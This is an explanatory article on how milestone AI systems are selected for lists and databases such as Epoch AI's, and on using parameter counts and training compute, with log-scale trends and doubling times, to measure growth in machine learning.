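# Selecting milestone AI systems and using parameter counts to measure progress

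## Trained systems, parameters and why people list milestones

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn a skill from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Researchers have built such programs since the early 1950s. The earliest had about ten adjustable numbers, called parameters, and the largest now have more than a trillion. People who study the field's growth and try to predict it use lists of milestone systems, which are machine-learning systems that the person compiling the list chose for their importance. Each entry gives the system's name, its date and some figures, usually including the number of parameters. The largest public list is the database of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. It held 3,731 models in November 2026.

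### Training and parameters

The simplest trained model is a straight line. Suppose three taxi rides of 1, 2 and 3 kilometres cost 4, 5 and 9 euros, and somebody wants to use the receipts to predict the fare for the next ride. A straight line gives fare = a + b × distance. The numbers a and b are the model's parameters, and training means finding values for them that bring the predictions close to the receipts, which are the training data. Closeness is usually measured by the sum of the squared errors. With a = 2 and b = 2, the line predicts 4, 6 and 8 euros, so the errors are 0, 1 and 1 and their squares add up to 2. With a = 1 and b = 2.5, it predicts 3.5, 6 and 8.5 euros, and the sum falls to 1.5, the lowest any straight line can reach on these receipts.

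Statisticians call this linear regression, and they were doing it long before anyone spoke of machine learning. It is also about the smallest neural network there is, as *Neural Networks as Linear Regression* (2026) explains to statisticians by translating the vocabulary. The slope b is what computer scientists call a weight, a number that multiplies an input. The intercept a is what they call a bias, a number that the model adds afterwards. (This kind of bias has nothing to do with prejudice.)

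A bigger network chains many such fits together. Each unit, called a node or neuron, multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function with a bend in it, called the activation function. One common activation function turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. Without the bend, the network could only fit a straight line, because chaining straight lines together produces another straight line.

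*Shallow Neural Networks* (2024), a set of lecture slides from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, starts with a network that has one input, one output and ten parameters. Each of the three nodes in the middle has one weight and one bias, which makes six parameters. The output has a weight for each middle node plus a bias, which makes four more. With four middle nodes and two outputs, the network has 18 parameters.

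In the taxi case, the eight extra parameters would let the fare line bend in up to three places, so the model could represent a minimum charge or a cheaper rate on long rides. But three receipts would be far too few to train it, because a network with ten parameters can fit three points exactly in infinitely many ways, many of which would predict the next fare badly.

For a straight line, a formula gives the best a and b in one step. Large networks have no such formula, so engineers train them by repeated correction. When the model's output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between neurons to improve it (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report*). The algorithm repeats this across all the examples and can change every weight and bias in the network.

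The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) defines a network's parameters as all the entries of its weight matrices and bias vectors, and notes that people often call all of them "weights". The designer chooses the number of layers and the number of nodes in each beforehand. These make up the architecture and are not parameters in this sense. Models other than neural networks also have parameters. The taxi line has two, whether or not anyone draws it as a network, and anyone compiling a list that goes back to 1952 has to count the adjustable numbers in some fairly unusual machines.

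### Data, compute and benchmarks

Llama 2 70B, a language model that Meta released in July 2023, has the same ingredients on a large scale. Epoch AI's *Records*, the guide to the fields of the organisation's database, uses it as the running example because Meta documented it unusually well. The model has 70 billion parameters. Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), going through the data once.

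Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a training run takes. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as one addition or one multiplication. (FLOP per second is a different thing, the speed of a chip, and the two are easy to confuse.) Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives a rule of thumb for language models that use all their parameters on every token. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many again. That makes six operations per parameter per token, so

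training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens × passes through the data.

For Llama 2 70B this comes to 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion, or 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The hardware gives a second estimate. Meta reported about 1.72 million chip-hours, on chips with a top speed of 312 trillion operations per second. If the chips averaged 40 per cent of that speed, the total is 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP. The two estimates differ by less than 10 per cent, while Epoch AI allows a factor of three even for records it labels "Confident".

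The formula also shows that training compute depends on the amount of training data, which a parameter count leaves out. Two models of the same size can differ tenfold in training compute if one was trained on ten times as much text.

Parameters, data and compute describe what went into a model. Its performance is harder to quantify, and the standard measure is the benchmark, which Bengio and colleagues define as a standardised test for comparing the performance of AI systems on a fixed set of tasks. They report that leading models correctly answered more than 80 per cent of GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. The state of the art is the best performance on a task by any system existing at the time.

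Benchmarks are poorly suited to long histories of AI. A score cannot rise above 100 per cent, so each test stops being informative once the best systems have mastered it, and no existing test would be meaningful for both a learning machine of 1952 and a language model of 2026. The number of parameters and the number of operations have no ceiling and mean at least roughly the same thing in both years, which is a large part of their appeal.

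### Growth on a logarithmic scale

In *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) fitted trend lines that run from about ten parameters in 1952 to about two trillion in 2022. On a linear chart one metre high, with two trillion at the top, the trend's 2018 level of about 30 million parameters would sit 0.015 millimetres above the bottom edge, so the thickness of the axis line would hide all the growth from 1952 to 2018.

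A logarithmic scale avoids this by giving equal distances to equal multiples. The step from 10 to 100 takes up as much space as the step from 100 billion to a trillion. Each factor of ten is an order of magnitude, and there are about 11.3 of them between 10 and two trillion. On the same metre of paper, each would get about 9 centimetres, and the 2018 level would be 57 centimetres up.

Something that grows by the same factor every year climbs such a chart in a straight line. If N is the number of parameters (or of FLOP) and t is the date in years, then

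log₁₀ N = α + βt,

where α sets the height of the line and the slope β is the number of orders of magnitude that N gains in a year. Real systems scatter around the line, and Villalobos and colleagues add a random term for the scatter. This is the log-linear trend line, which turns up in nearly every study of AI growth. It is the taxi fit again, with dates for distances and logarithms for fares: a model with two parameters, which the researcher trains on a list of systems.

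Most people find a doubling time easier to picture than a slope. N doubles whenever log₁₀ N rises by log₁₀ 2, which is 0.301. If the line has a slope of β per year, N doubles every 0.301 / β years.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the training compute of frontier language models, those trained with the most compute, has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The logarithm of 5 is 0.699, so the slope is about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. Dividing 0.301, the logarithm of 2, by 0.7 gives a doubling time of 0.43 years, or 5.2 months. The performance that a dollar buys in AI chips has grown by 49 per cent a year since 2023, a slope of 0.17, so the same calculation gives a doubling time of about 1.7 years.

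Published slopes need some care because authors round them. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) reports that training compute grew by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year between 1952 and 2010, doubling every 21.3 months. But 0.301 / 0.2 gives 1.5 years, or 18 months. The figures differ because the slope before rounding was nearer 0.17. A printed "0.2" can stand for anything between 0.15 and 0.25, which correspond to doubling times of 24 and 14 months. Where a source gives both figures, the doubling time is more reliable.

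Differences of that size matter a good deal when someone extrapolates the trend. Over five years, a quantity that doubles every six months grows about a thousandfold, and one that doubles every twelve months grows 32-fold.

Errors in single entries matter less, at least over long periods. A parameter count that is wrong by a factor of three is off by about half an order of magnitude, or 4 centimetres on the metre-high chart, which is barely visible across seventy years of growth. But model size grew by only about 0.1 orders of magnitude a year before 2018, so the same error equals about five years of growth and can easily reverse a comparison of two neighbouring systems from that period.

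### Why forecasters need a list

Sevilla and colleagues open with questions that forecasters would like to answer, such as how much better computer vision will be in a decade or which jobs machines will be able to do. Nobody can read the answers off a chart, so Sevilla and colleagues instead extrapolate a quantity that correlates with ability and has grown regularly. They chose training compute, while others have used the number of parameters.

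The argument depends on three claims: that the quantity has grown at a certain rate, that the growth will continue, and that ability will keep pace with it. A list of systems can establish only the first. Villalobos and colleagues suggest that growth could slow if models beyond some trillions of parameters prove hard to build for lack of memory to hold the weights. Still, projecting growth forward requires the past rate, which is calculated from particular systems, each plotted on the chart with a year and a number that somebody had to look up.

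A complete record of trained systems would be ideal, but it is impossible. Even fitting a line to data in a spreadsheet counts as training a model. Students train networks as homework, and companies train models that they never describe in public. Epoch AI's *AI Models*, the public page of the database, describes its list as non-exhaustive because public information is limited, even though an automated search looks for new models every week and staff add others by hand. Random sampling, the usual solution when a population is too big to count, doesn't work either, because there is no register of trained systems to sample from.

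So compilers choose systems by importance. This has some advantage over a fair sample of everything ever trained, which would consist mostly of homework exercises and spreadsheet models. The trend in such a sample would be of little use for predicting what the strongest systems will be like in 2030. Sevilla and colleagues suggest that the models with the most training compute arguably deserve the most attention, because they are the most likely to advance the frontier. But the trend line then depends on somebody's judgement of what was important.

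Anyone who draws up such a list therefore has to decide which systems to include and what to measure about them. Jaime Sevilla, Pablo Villalobos and Juan Felipe Cerón, who compiled a list of 139 systems in 2021, began with the number of parameters because earlier work had tied it to performance and because it is a rough proxy for a model's complexity. Epoch AI's *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning* adds that the number is usually already available or easy to estimate from a published description of the architecture.

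The last of these reasons probably mattered most. In an earlier call for contributions, Sevilla described the parameter count as "hardly the most important metric", but a particularly easy one to estimate. Volunteers had to supply only a reference, a date, a domain such as language or vision, the main task, and the count itself. Convenience is a decent reason to collect a number first, even if it is a weak reason to think the number matters, because a column full of blanks shows no trend. Parameter counts are still easier to obtain than training compute. Of the 3,731 models in the database, Epoch AI has a parameter count for 2,377 (64 per cent) and a training compute figure for only 1,429 (38 per cent).

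## The lists and databases of milestone systems

Historians and researchers singled out important AI systems long before anyone compiled datasets of them. The people who built the datasets took many of their entries from these older accounts and adopted some of the same habits in choosing systems.

### How historians choose

Most histories of AI are narratives, which have room for only a few systems. The historian of computing Thomas Haigh is writing a short one, and in *Artificial Intelligence*, the slides of a talk, he describes the challenge as compressing almost 70 years into about 40,000 words. At that length, a system is included if it advances the story, which depends on the historian's view of the period. In a column for *Communications of the ACM*, Haigh argues that there was no "first AI winter" (a period when funding and interest dry up) and that the AI community grew steadily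 through the 1970s. A historian who believes that winter happened has less reason to look for milestones in those years.

Recent histories of AI often feature the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. *Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) opens with an anonymous vision researcher's memory of it. In this account, the best established entries had error rates of about 27 per cent until the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton sent in a young outsider whose network, now known as AlexNet, got 17. Such histories tend to focus on when a method became widely noticed, which can be years after it first worked, and the contest is a doubtful starting point for deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers). Sevilla and colleagues point out that models at least as large had existed since the early 2000s, that researchers had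 trained similar networks on graphics chips by 2006, and that a 2010 network had nine hidden layers to AlexNet's eight. They date the deep learning era from 2010.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who works on neural networks, has for years taken the opposite approach of asking who did it first. Schmidhuber (2013), in *My First Deep Learning System of 1991*, gives a timeline of the field from 1962 and describes himself as "obsessed with proper credit assignment". Schmidhuber (2015), in *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*, argues that the inventor of a method should get credit for inventing it, and that whoever made it popular should get credit only for that. Schmidhuber (2022) applies the same rule to the whole field in *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning*, which he revised as recently as December 2025.

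Claims of priority bring forgotten early work to light, but they also tend to present a resemblance as an invention. One dispute is over how much Schmidhuber's work of the early 1990s anticipated the Transformer, the 2017 network design used in nearly all large language models. The blogger akmaier, in *Five Months in Munich*, rejects both the view that Schmidhuber simply invented Transformers in 1991 and the view that his early work was only a vague precursor. That seems sensible for the history of ideas, but it doesn't tell someone compiling a database which date to enter. A list of the first appearance of each idea will include more early systems, mostly tiny ones, than a list of the versions that people went on to use.

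Citation networks rely less on one author's judgement. Cardon and colleagues collected 27,656 publications that mention "artificial intelligence" and took the 100 authors cited most in them. They linked authors who were regularly cited together, and a clustering algorithm split the network into two camps. One camp had worked on symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate symbols according to explicit rules, and the other mostly on neural networks and other kinds of machine learning.

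Citation analysis produces a map of people, so somebody still has to decide which of a famous researcher's systems belongs on a list. Influential papers also collect citations whether or not they describe a working machine. Deep learning papers still cite Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts's 1943 article, which proposed a formal model of a neuron but did not train a system. New work does badly because citations take years to build up, and a commercial product may have no paper to cite.

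### From 15 systems to 238

In 2018 OpenAI published *AI and Compute*, which plotted the training compute of 15 systems. OpenAI wanted to track an input to AI progress and chose compute because it is much easier to quantify than better algorithms or data. The chart included only systems that were fairly well known, used a lot of compute for their time, and had enough published detail to estimate that compute.

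OpenAI's researchers used the same two methods that Epoch AI later applied to Llama 2 70B. They counted operations when a paper described the network fully, and otherwise estimated compute from the hardware, usually assuming the chips ran at a third of their top speed. For AlexNet they used both methods and got 4.7 × 10¹⁷ and 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. They confirmed most of their figures with the papers' authors and aimed to be right within a factor of two or three.

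The requirement of heavy compute excluded some very important work. OpenAI put six such results in an appendix, among them the Transformer. By OpenAI's figures, the Transformer took about 15 times as much compute to train as AlexNet. The system at the top of the chart, a Go-playing program called AlphaGo Zero from the same year as the Transformer, took 300,000 times as much as AlexNet, and so nearly 20,000 times as much as the Transformer. Yet the Transformer has had far more influence on later work. Excluding such work did no harm to OpenAI's purpose, which was to show how fast the largest training runs were growing, but it would leave a serious gap in a list of milestones.

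A 2019 addendum extended the chart back to the perceptron, an early neural network that OpenAI dates to 1959. Sevilla and colleagues count ten additional papers in it. Many of the old papers omitted hardware details, so OpenAI's researchers rebuilt some of the models to count their operations, aiming only for the right order of magnitude.

The 2021 list of 139 systems by Sevilla, Villalobos and Cerón was much broader, and recorded parameters instead of compute. They hoped it would help separate progress due to better algorithms from progress due to bigger models. Their article, now on Epoch AI's website, lists about two dozen sources they used as starting points. These include lists of best-paper awards, a study of citations in language research, a Wikipedia article about a race for driverless cars, and a web page called "Who Invented Backpropagation?". The selection drew on historical accounts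 and claims about who came first, as well as citation counts.

They then read hundreds of technical papers to find the parameter counts, and offered readers $5 for each mistake they found or system they added, up to a total of $600, enough for 120 submissions. Five dollars is a small reward for work such as recalculating the size of a network from the 1980s.

The compilers acknowledged several biases in the list. It favoured recent systems (114 of the 139 date from 2000 or later), academic papers, publications in English, and systems that they "personally found interesting or impressive". They also tended to include papers whose parameter counts were easy to find, particularly papers about models built to test how large a model could be. This last bias is probably the most awkward for a list meant to measure size, since it means that some systems were included because they were large.

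In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues compiled a set of 123 systems with training compute, and Villalobos and colleagues compiled one of 238 systems with parameter counts. Both sets drew on the 2021 work, and Sevilla and colleagues ask readers to cite their dataset under a 2021 title that lists Sevilla, Villalobos and Cerón first. The search had widened to include Papers With Code, a website that collected research papers with their code and ranked models on benchmarks, and the most cited papers from the top conferences. For systems from 2020 onwards, which had had little time to gather citations, Sevilla and colleagues relied on their own judgement.

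Villalobos and colleagues included only the largest model from each paper. This prevents a paper with ten versions of a network from being counted ten times, but it also leaves many mid-sized models out of the record. Four fifths of their systems date from after 2010, and they warn that the data is reliable only for the last decade.

Sevilla and colleagues mention that they had seen few corrections since making their data public, which could mean that the data contained few mistakes or that few people had checked it.

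### Epoch AI's database

The parameter study's team was by then working at Epoch AI, which has maintained the collection ever since. The *Epoch Database Guide*, from early 2024, describes the process at that time. Staff, contractors and volunteers could all propose a system, and Epoch AI paid a bounty for missing ones. A database manager reviewed entries from outside before they were added.

Reviewers were to spot-check new contributors' work and look for implausible values, for instance by asking whether a model was much larger or smaller than its peers. They did not have to redo the calculations. This test is reasonable and takes little effort, but a wrong figure that moves an unusual system closer to the trend line will probably pass, while one that puts a system far from the line will attract attention.

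Each model has one record. The table shows part of Epoch AI's record for Llama 2 70B and, for each field, the share of all 3,731 models that had an entry in November 2026.

| Field | Entry for Llama 2 70B | Models with an entry |
|---|---|---|
| Publication date | 18 July 2023 | 100% |
| Organisation | Meta AI | 98% |
| Domain | Language | 98% |
| Parameters | 70 billion | 64% |
| Citations | 16,911 | 40% |
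| Training compute | 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 38% |
| Training hardware | Nvidia A100 | 32% |
| Number of chips | 1,000 | 23% |
| Passes through the data | 1 | 22% |
| Training time | 1,728 hours | 15% |
| Cost of training compute (2023 dollars) | $1,102,561.19 | 6% |

Nearly all entries record who made a model and when, but far fewer record how they made it. Many of the figures are Epoch AI's own estimates. The compute entry for Llama 2 70B is midway between two Epoch AI estimates, one based on the hardware and the other on the number of operations. The cost is also calculated, from the price of the chips and the energy they used, so the 19 cents in that figure are not meaningful. A free-text field shows the working so that outsiders can check it, but only 45 per cent of models have such notes for their compute or other figures.

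Another field records how far to trust the numbers. Epoch AI uses three grades, each of which stands for a 90 per cent confidence interval. The true value should lie within a factor of 3 of the recorded one for a "Confident" record, within a factor of 10 for "Likely", and within a factor of 31 (one and a half orders of magnitude) for "Speculative". For a "Speculative" record of 10²⁴ FLOP, the interval runs from about 3 × 10²² to 3 × 10²⁵, a nearly thousandfold range.

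Epoch AI rates a record "Confident" if the developers reported everything, or if the missing details can't make much difference. For example, developers often don't report how hard the chips worked, but for language models this usually falls within a narrow range, 30 to 50 per cent of top speed. MedBERT, a medical language model, is rated "Likely" because its developers reported a week of training on a single chip but not the numerical precision, which could change the result fourfold. GPT-4 is rated "Speculative" because Epoch AI had to rely on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of the training.

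Each record gets only one grade, which describes the least certain of its parameter count, training compute and dataset size, usually training compute. A "Speculative" model may therefore have a parameter count that its developers published and nobody disputes, and a user who drops all such records out of caution will lose some reliable counts.

The meaning of the grades has also changed. The older guide defined them in words. "Likely", for example, meant that staff had made assumptions but had most of the key information. Epoch AI's *Changelog* dates the switch to confidence intervals to June 2024.

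Of the 3,731 models, 1,128 (30 per cent) passed at least one of the notability tests and are labelled "notable". The rest were added in other ways. For example, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) mentions models that staff found while studying algorithms or AI for biology.

Coverage is uneven over time. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, only 215 of the 3,545 models in the database in June 2026 dated from before 2010. For those years Epoch AI took notable models from textbooks and reviews rather than searching systematically, so the record of the first six decades largely reflects which models historians chose to mention. Coverage is best for language and vision models since 2018, with 1,801 and 536 entries respectively. Epoch AI aims to add the most prominent releases within days, but less prominent ones can take months.

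### Frontier and large-scale models

Two subsets overlap with the notable models. One is frontier models, which ranked near the top by training compute when they came out, so the compute needed to qualify rises as training runs grow. The exact cutoff is unclear. On the database's public page and in the documentation's overview, Epoch AI defines the frontier as the top 10, but in the guide to the fields it uses the top 5 and counts 138 models. The changelog records only that staff "clarified" the criterion in May 2025.

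The choice of definition matters to anyone who quotes a growth rate for "frontier models", since a top-10 list includes models trained with less compute and its trend line will sit lower. The safest course is to download the table and rank the models oneself. Under either definition, a model can be ranked only if someone has estimated its training compute, which excludes most of the database.

Large-scale models are those trained with more than 10²³ FLOP. Llama 2 70B used about eight times that much. The threshold is fixed, which suits regulators because they write fixed numbers into law. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) gives the compute thresholds in American and European rules as one motive for collecting the data. It reports 81 large-scale models and another 86 that might qualify but lacked confirmed details. By November 2026, Epoch AI had marked 521 models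 as certainly or possibly above the threshold.

Rahman and colleagues searched very differently from the 2021 effort, which used reviews and prize lists. They examined the top model on every Papers With Code benchmark with more than 100 results, and all the models on that site with at least a billion parameters. They also examined models of that size on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, that had been downloaded more than 100 times. They ran web searches in 15 languages other than English and read the first 100 results for each keyword. They found many models new to them by searching the Chinese engine Baidu for phrases such as "trillion parameter".

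Searches of the scholarly literature added nothing that the other methods had missed. This is less surprising given that only 17 of the 81 models had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference. Citations are a poor way to find the largest models of the 2020s, though historians of the field reasonably rely on them for the 1980s. Parameter counts were useful as a quick way to decide which models were worth a compute estimate.

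### Other collections, and who uses the data

Sevilla and colleagues describe three lists besides Epoch AI's that were active in 2022. Akronomicon, by the company LightOn, was a public leaderboard of large models. Computer Progress gathered the performance and training compute of models on common benchmarks, and AI Tracker recorded what modern models could do. Sevilla and colleagues worked with all three and copied part of their data, with permission, so when two of these lists agree on a figure, one may have taken it from the other.

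The consultant Alan Thompson keeps a table of more than 800 language models, which he fills in by hand on the day each model launches. Epoch AI has used it as a source of entries. Thompson (2026) prints disclosed figures in regular type and his own estimates in italics, and explains that an estimate of 2 trillion parameters means roughly 1 to 3 trillion. He bases his estimates on the price of using a model, its benchmark scores, the hardware its developer could have had, and comparison with models whose size is public. He also uses rumours and private information from several laboratories.

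As evidence that his method works, Thompson cites Grok-3 and Grok-4, two models from Elon Musk's company xAI. He had estimated 3 trillion parameters for each, and Musk gave the same figure in November 2025. This is a fair success, but Musk said both were based on one 3-trillion-parameter model, so it counts as a single correct estimate, and Thompson chose the example himself. His table is updated quickly and covers companies that publish nothing, so it is useful for a first guess. Epoch AI's written calculations are a better basis for a trend line, because figures that rest partly on private conversations are hard for others to check.

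Most readers see Epoch AI's data in other organisations' publications. Our World in Data's interactive chart *Notable AI models* used a copy of the data from 26 November 2026 and lets readers colour the models by whether the developer reported the training compute or Epoch AI estimated it. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI uses the notable models for its annual survey of the field. Its *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable models for 2025, 87 from industry and one from academia.

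Stanford HAI also reports that developers released fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024, with the total in its chart of models by type of access falling from 98 to 95. A handful of late entries for 2025 would reverse that fall. The chart uses a snapshot of Epoch AI's database from 12 February 2026, six weeks after the end of the year, when Epoch AI may still have been adding the less prominent releases of 2025. Models from 2024 had also had a year longer to collect citations. Stanford HAI warns that the data is not a census and that the yearly totals change as Epoch AI adds models.

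## Which systems count as machine learning

Epoch AI checks that a system is a machine-learning model before considering whether it is notable. There must be reliable documentation that the model exists and is relevant to machine learning. The model must include a learning component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data or experience rather than from hand-written instructions. Someone must also have trained the model, which rules out theoretical descriptions without experimental results.

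A model doesn't have to be notable to be included in Epoch AI's database, although one worked example in the documentation conflicts with this. Epoch AI marks *Scaling scaling laws with board games*, a 2021 paper that reports small trained models, for exclusion because it meets none of the notability criteria. Applying that reasoning consistently would remove the 70 per cent of the database that isn't notable, but Epoch AI's *Downloads* page still includes those models in its file of all models.

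Sevilla and colleagues used different conditions in 2022, choosing systems mainly from papers with an explicit learning component, experimental results and an advance on the state of the art. The last requirement can exclude important parts of the field's history, because many breakthroughs in neural networks performed worse than other techniques of their time. Epoch AI now acknowledges this, and treats a state-of-the-art result as only one of several ways for a model to be notable.

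By early 2024, Epoch AI required a system to have documentation, a learning component and an entry in every mandatory field. These fields were the name, the publication date and the date of the last change, which the software filled in automatically. Epoch AI did not separately require training, so on a literal reading, a detailed design for a learning machine that nobody ever built would have qualified.

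### SNARC and the requirement of training

Epoch AI illustrates the current rule with two works by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. The first is SNARC, the Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, which Minsky built with Dean Edmonds. It was a network of about 40 artificial synapses, each with a knob that set its probability of passing on a signal. When the machine did something right, the operator pressed a button, and a motor turned the knobs of the synapses that had just been active. The knob positions were the parameters, which the operator trained by pressing the button.

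SNARC has no dedicated paper, but Epoch AI includes it because other sources confirm its existence and because it was one of the first neural learning systems. Because SNARC is thinly documented, its date varies between sources and its training compute is missing from Epoch AI's table of models and their training hardware, which runs to September 2025. That table dates the machine to 8 January 1952, while *Timeline of machine learning* gives 1951.

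The second work is Minsky's *Theory of neural-analog reinforcement systems and its application to the brain model problem*. Epoch AI considers it historically significant too, but excludes it because it is entirely theoretical. This seems right for a database of measurements, since a theory has no trained parameters or training operations to count. The same condition excludes McCulloch and Pitts's 1943 neuron model and the "learning machine" that Alan Turing proposed in 1950.

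The table includes new training methods only through models trained with them. Adam, a popular algorithm for adjusting a network's parameters, appears as "ADAM (CIFAR-10)", a network that its inventors trained on a standard set of small images. Dropout, which switches off random nodes during training, has four entries with the same date in June 2012, one for each dataset on which its inventors tried it. The compute figures for three of them range from 4.3 × 10¹⁵ to 2.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, a 60-fold difference. These figures reflect the choice of demonstration and don't measure how much the invention mattered.

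### Hard cases

A system can count as machine learning even if it learns very little. The earliest entry in the table is Claude Shannon's Theseus of 1950, a mechanical mouse in a maze of 25 squares. A magnet under the floor moved the mouse, and relays stored the direction in which it had last left each square. On its first run the mouse found the target by trial and error, and on the second it went straight there. Epoch AI puts the training compute at 40 FLOP.

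Theseus can count as machine learning because Shannon did not write its route by hand and Epoch AI's condition doesn't mention generalisation, although nothing Theseus stored would help it in a maze it hadn't explored. A stricter rule could exclude this as memory rather than learning, but it would also have to classify the many later programs that combine the two.

Arthur Samuel's checkers program at IBM is one of them. It looked several moves ahead and scored each resulting position by a weighted sum of features that Samuel had chosen, such as the difference in pieces. The program improved both by storing positions it had already evaluated, much as Theseus stored directions, and by adjusting the weights as it played against a version of itself. Adjusting the weights is learning by any definition, and is close to fitting the taxi line with more terms. The table lists the program as "Samuel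 Neural Checkers", with 4.3 × 10⁸ FLOP, although it contained no neural network. The entry has the date of Samuel's 1959 paper, but *Timeline of machine learning* dates the start of his work to 1952.

ELIZA, the famous chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s, clearly doesn't count as machine learning because it has no learning component. It looked for keywords in the user's sentence and rearranged the words according to templates that Weizenbaum had written. Conversations never changed how it worked.

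*Eras of Artificial Intelligence* gives MYCIN and XCON as examples of rule-based expert systems. MYCIN advised doctors on bacterial infections, using hundreds of rules that its builders had worked out with specialists. Many of the rules included a number for how strongly the evidence supported the conclusion. These numbers resemble parameters, but the specialists chose them using their own judgement and no training adjusted them, so MYCIN does not count as machine learning. Systems that use rules can still qualify. The table includes Golem, a 1992 program that derived a set of logical rules from examples.

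Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is the most debatable entry. Its strength came largely from searching up to 200 million positions a second on special chips. IBM's engineers designed the function that scored the positions, with about 8,000 features, and set most of its values by hand. They tuned some of the values automatically, which was apparently enough for Epoch AI to include Deep Blue in the table. Epoch AI requires a learning component but doesn't say how large a part of the system it must be. A parameter count for Deep Blue would require knowing which values were tuned automatically, because counting all 8,000 would include those set by hand. The table gives no compute figure for Deep Blue.

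If Deep Blue counts as machine learning, so does Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Watson generated many candidate answers and scored each with a large number of separate programs. A statistical model trained on old quiz questions then combined each answer's scores into a confidence level. This trained model was essential to choosing an answer, whereas training mattered much less in Deep Blue. Yet Watson isn't in the table. ELIZA, MYCIN and XCON are also missing, but the table covers only part of the database, so a system's absence is weak evidence that it was excluded. Most likely, nobody has added Watson to the database or marked it as notable.

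A system can also meet every criterion for inclusion and still be missing from a chart, because Epoch AI plots only models for which it has an estimate of the quantity shown. SNARC and Deep Blue, for example, don't appear in any plot of training compute.

### What the rule leaves out

The learning requirement excludes much of the first three decades of AI research. Besides ELIZA and the expert systems, it excludes the Logic Theorist, a 1956 program that proved theorems in logic, and most work by the symbolic AI researchers whom Cardon and colleagues identified in their citation network. A reader who relied only on the database would think that AI research before 1980 consisted mainly of small pattern recognisers.

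There is a good practical reason to leave out hand-coded systems. They have no trained parameters and no training compute, and zero can't be plotted on a logarithmic scale. One could count their rules or lines of code instead, but hand-written rules aren't comparable to trained weights, so a trend line that included both wouldn't track any single quantity.

The argument against excluding hand-built programs is that they were often better than the ones that learned. The table includes NeuroChess, a 1994 program that learned to evaluate positions, with 8.6 × 10¹¹ FLOP. NeuroChess lost most of its games to GNU Chess, which the rule excludes because its evaluation was written by hand. A reader who took the entries as a record of what computers could do would considerably underestimate computer chess in the 1990s.

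Excluding hand-written programs does no harm to Sevilla and colleagues' study of how fast training has grown. But it matters to anyone who uses the same list to connect growth in size with growth in ability, because part of the apparent progress since 1950 is learned systems catching up with hand-written programs.

### What counts as one entry

Developers usually produce several versions of a model, including different sizes, checkpoints (copies of the parameters saved partway through training), and versions trained further for special purposes. Epoch AI's rule is to prefer the version that used the most compute and to add others if they are notable in their own right. OpenAI's InstructGPT, a 2022 language model trained partly on people's ratings of its answers, has entries for 175 billion, 6 billion and 1.3 billion parameters. The smallest arguably merits its own entry because raters preferred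 its answers to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

The version with the most compute isn't always the one with the most parameters. Nvidia's 2019 language model Megatron-LM has one entry with 1.2 billion parameters and 1.1 × 10²² FLOP, and another with 8.3 billion parameters and 9.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. The rule, if applied strictly, would keep the smaller model and reduce the recorded parameter count by a factor of seven. The 20 per cent difference in compute is well within the error of such estimates, so the choice would be close to arbitrary.

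As another safeguard, the 2024 guide included an "Exclude" field that staff could use to keep the smaller members of a model family out of statistical analyses. The field still appears in a March 2026 copy of the frontier-model data on the data-sharing site DataHub.

Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on more specialised data, causes a different kind of double counting. Under the 2024 guide, a model's training compute includes both the original training and the fine-tuning. The table lists 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Google's PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters. Google trained PaLM further to make Minerva, which specialised in mathematics, and two general models, Flan-PaLM and U-PaLM. These three are listed at 2.7, 2.5 and 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP respectively. The four entries total 10.2 × 10²⁴, but Google's computers performed only about 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations, because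 three of the entries repeat PaLM's training. A chart of parameter counts would likewise show four points at 540 billion for what was mostly one training run.

Including the original training is still reasonable when looking at each model on its own, since Minerva, for example, could not exist without it. The database has fields for the base model and the fine-tuning compute, so users can remove the repeats.

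Developers often train a model many times to find good settings, such as the number of layers, but papers seldom report these trial runs. Sevilla and colleagues counted only the final run.

### Models and the systems built from them

Many famous results come from systems in which a trained model is one of several parts. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo combined neural networks with a tree search. The networks suggested moves and estimated who was winning, while the search was a hand-written procedure for exploring possible continuations. Epoch AI has separate entries for four versions of AlphaGo, called Fan, Lee, Master and Zero.

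AlphaGo Zero's search greatly improves its play but has no trained parameters, so the parameter count is the same with or without it. DeepMind rated the full system at 5,185 on the Elo scale, which predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. The network alone, choosing moves without search, rated 3,055, a little below the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, the oldest of the four versions.

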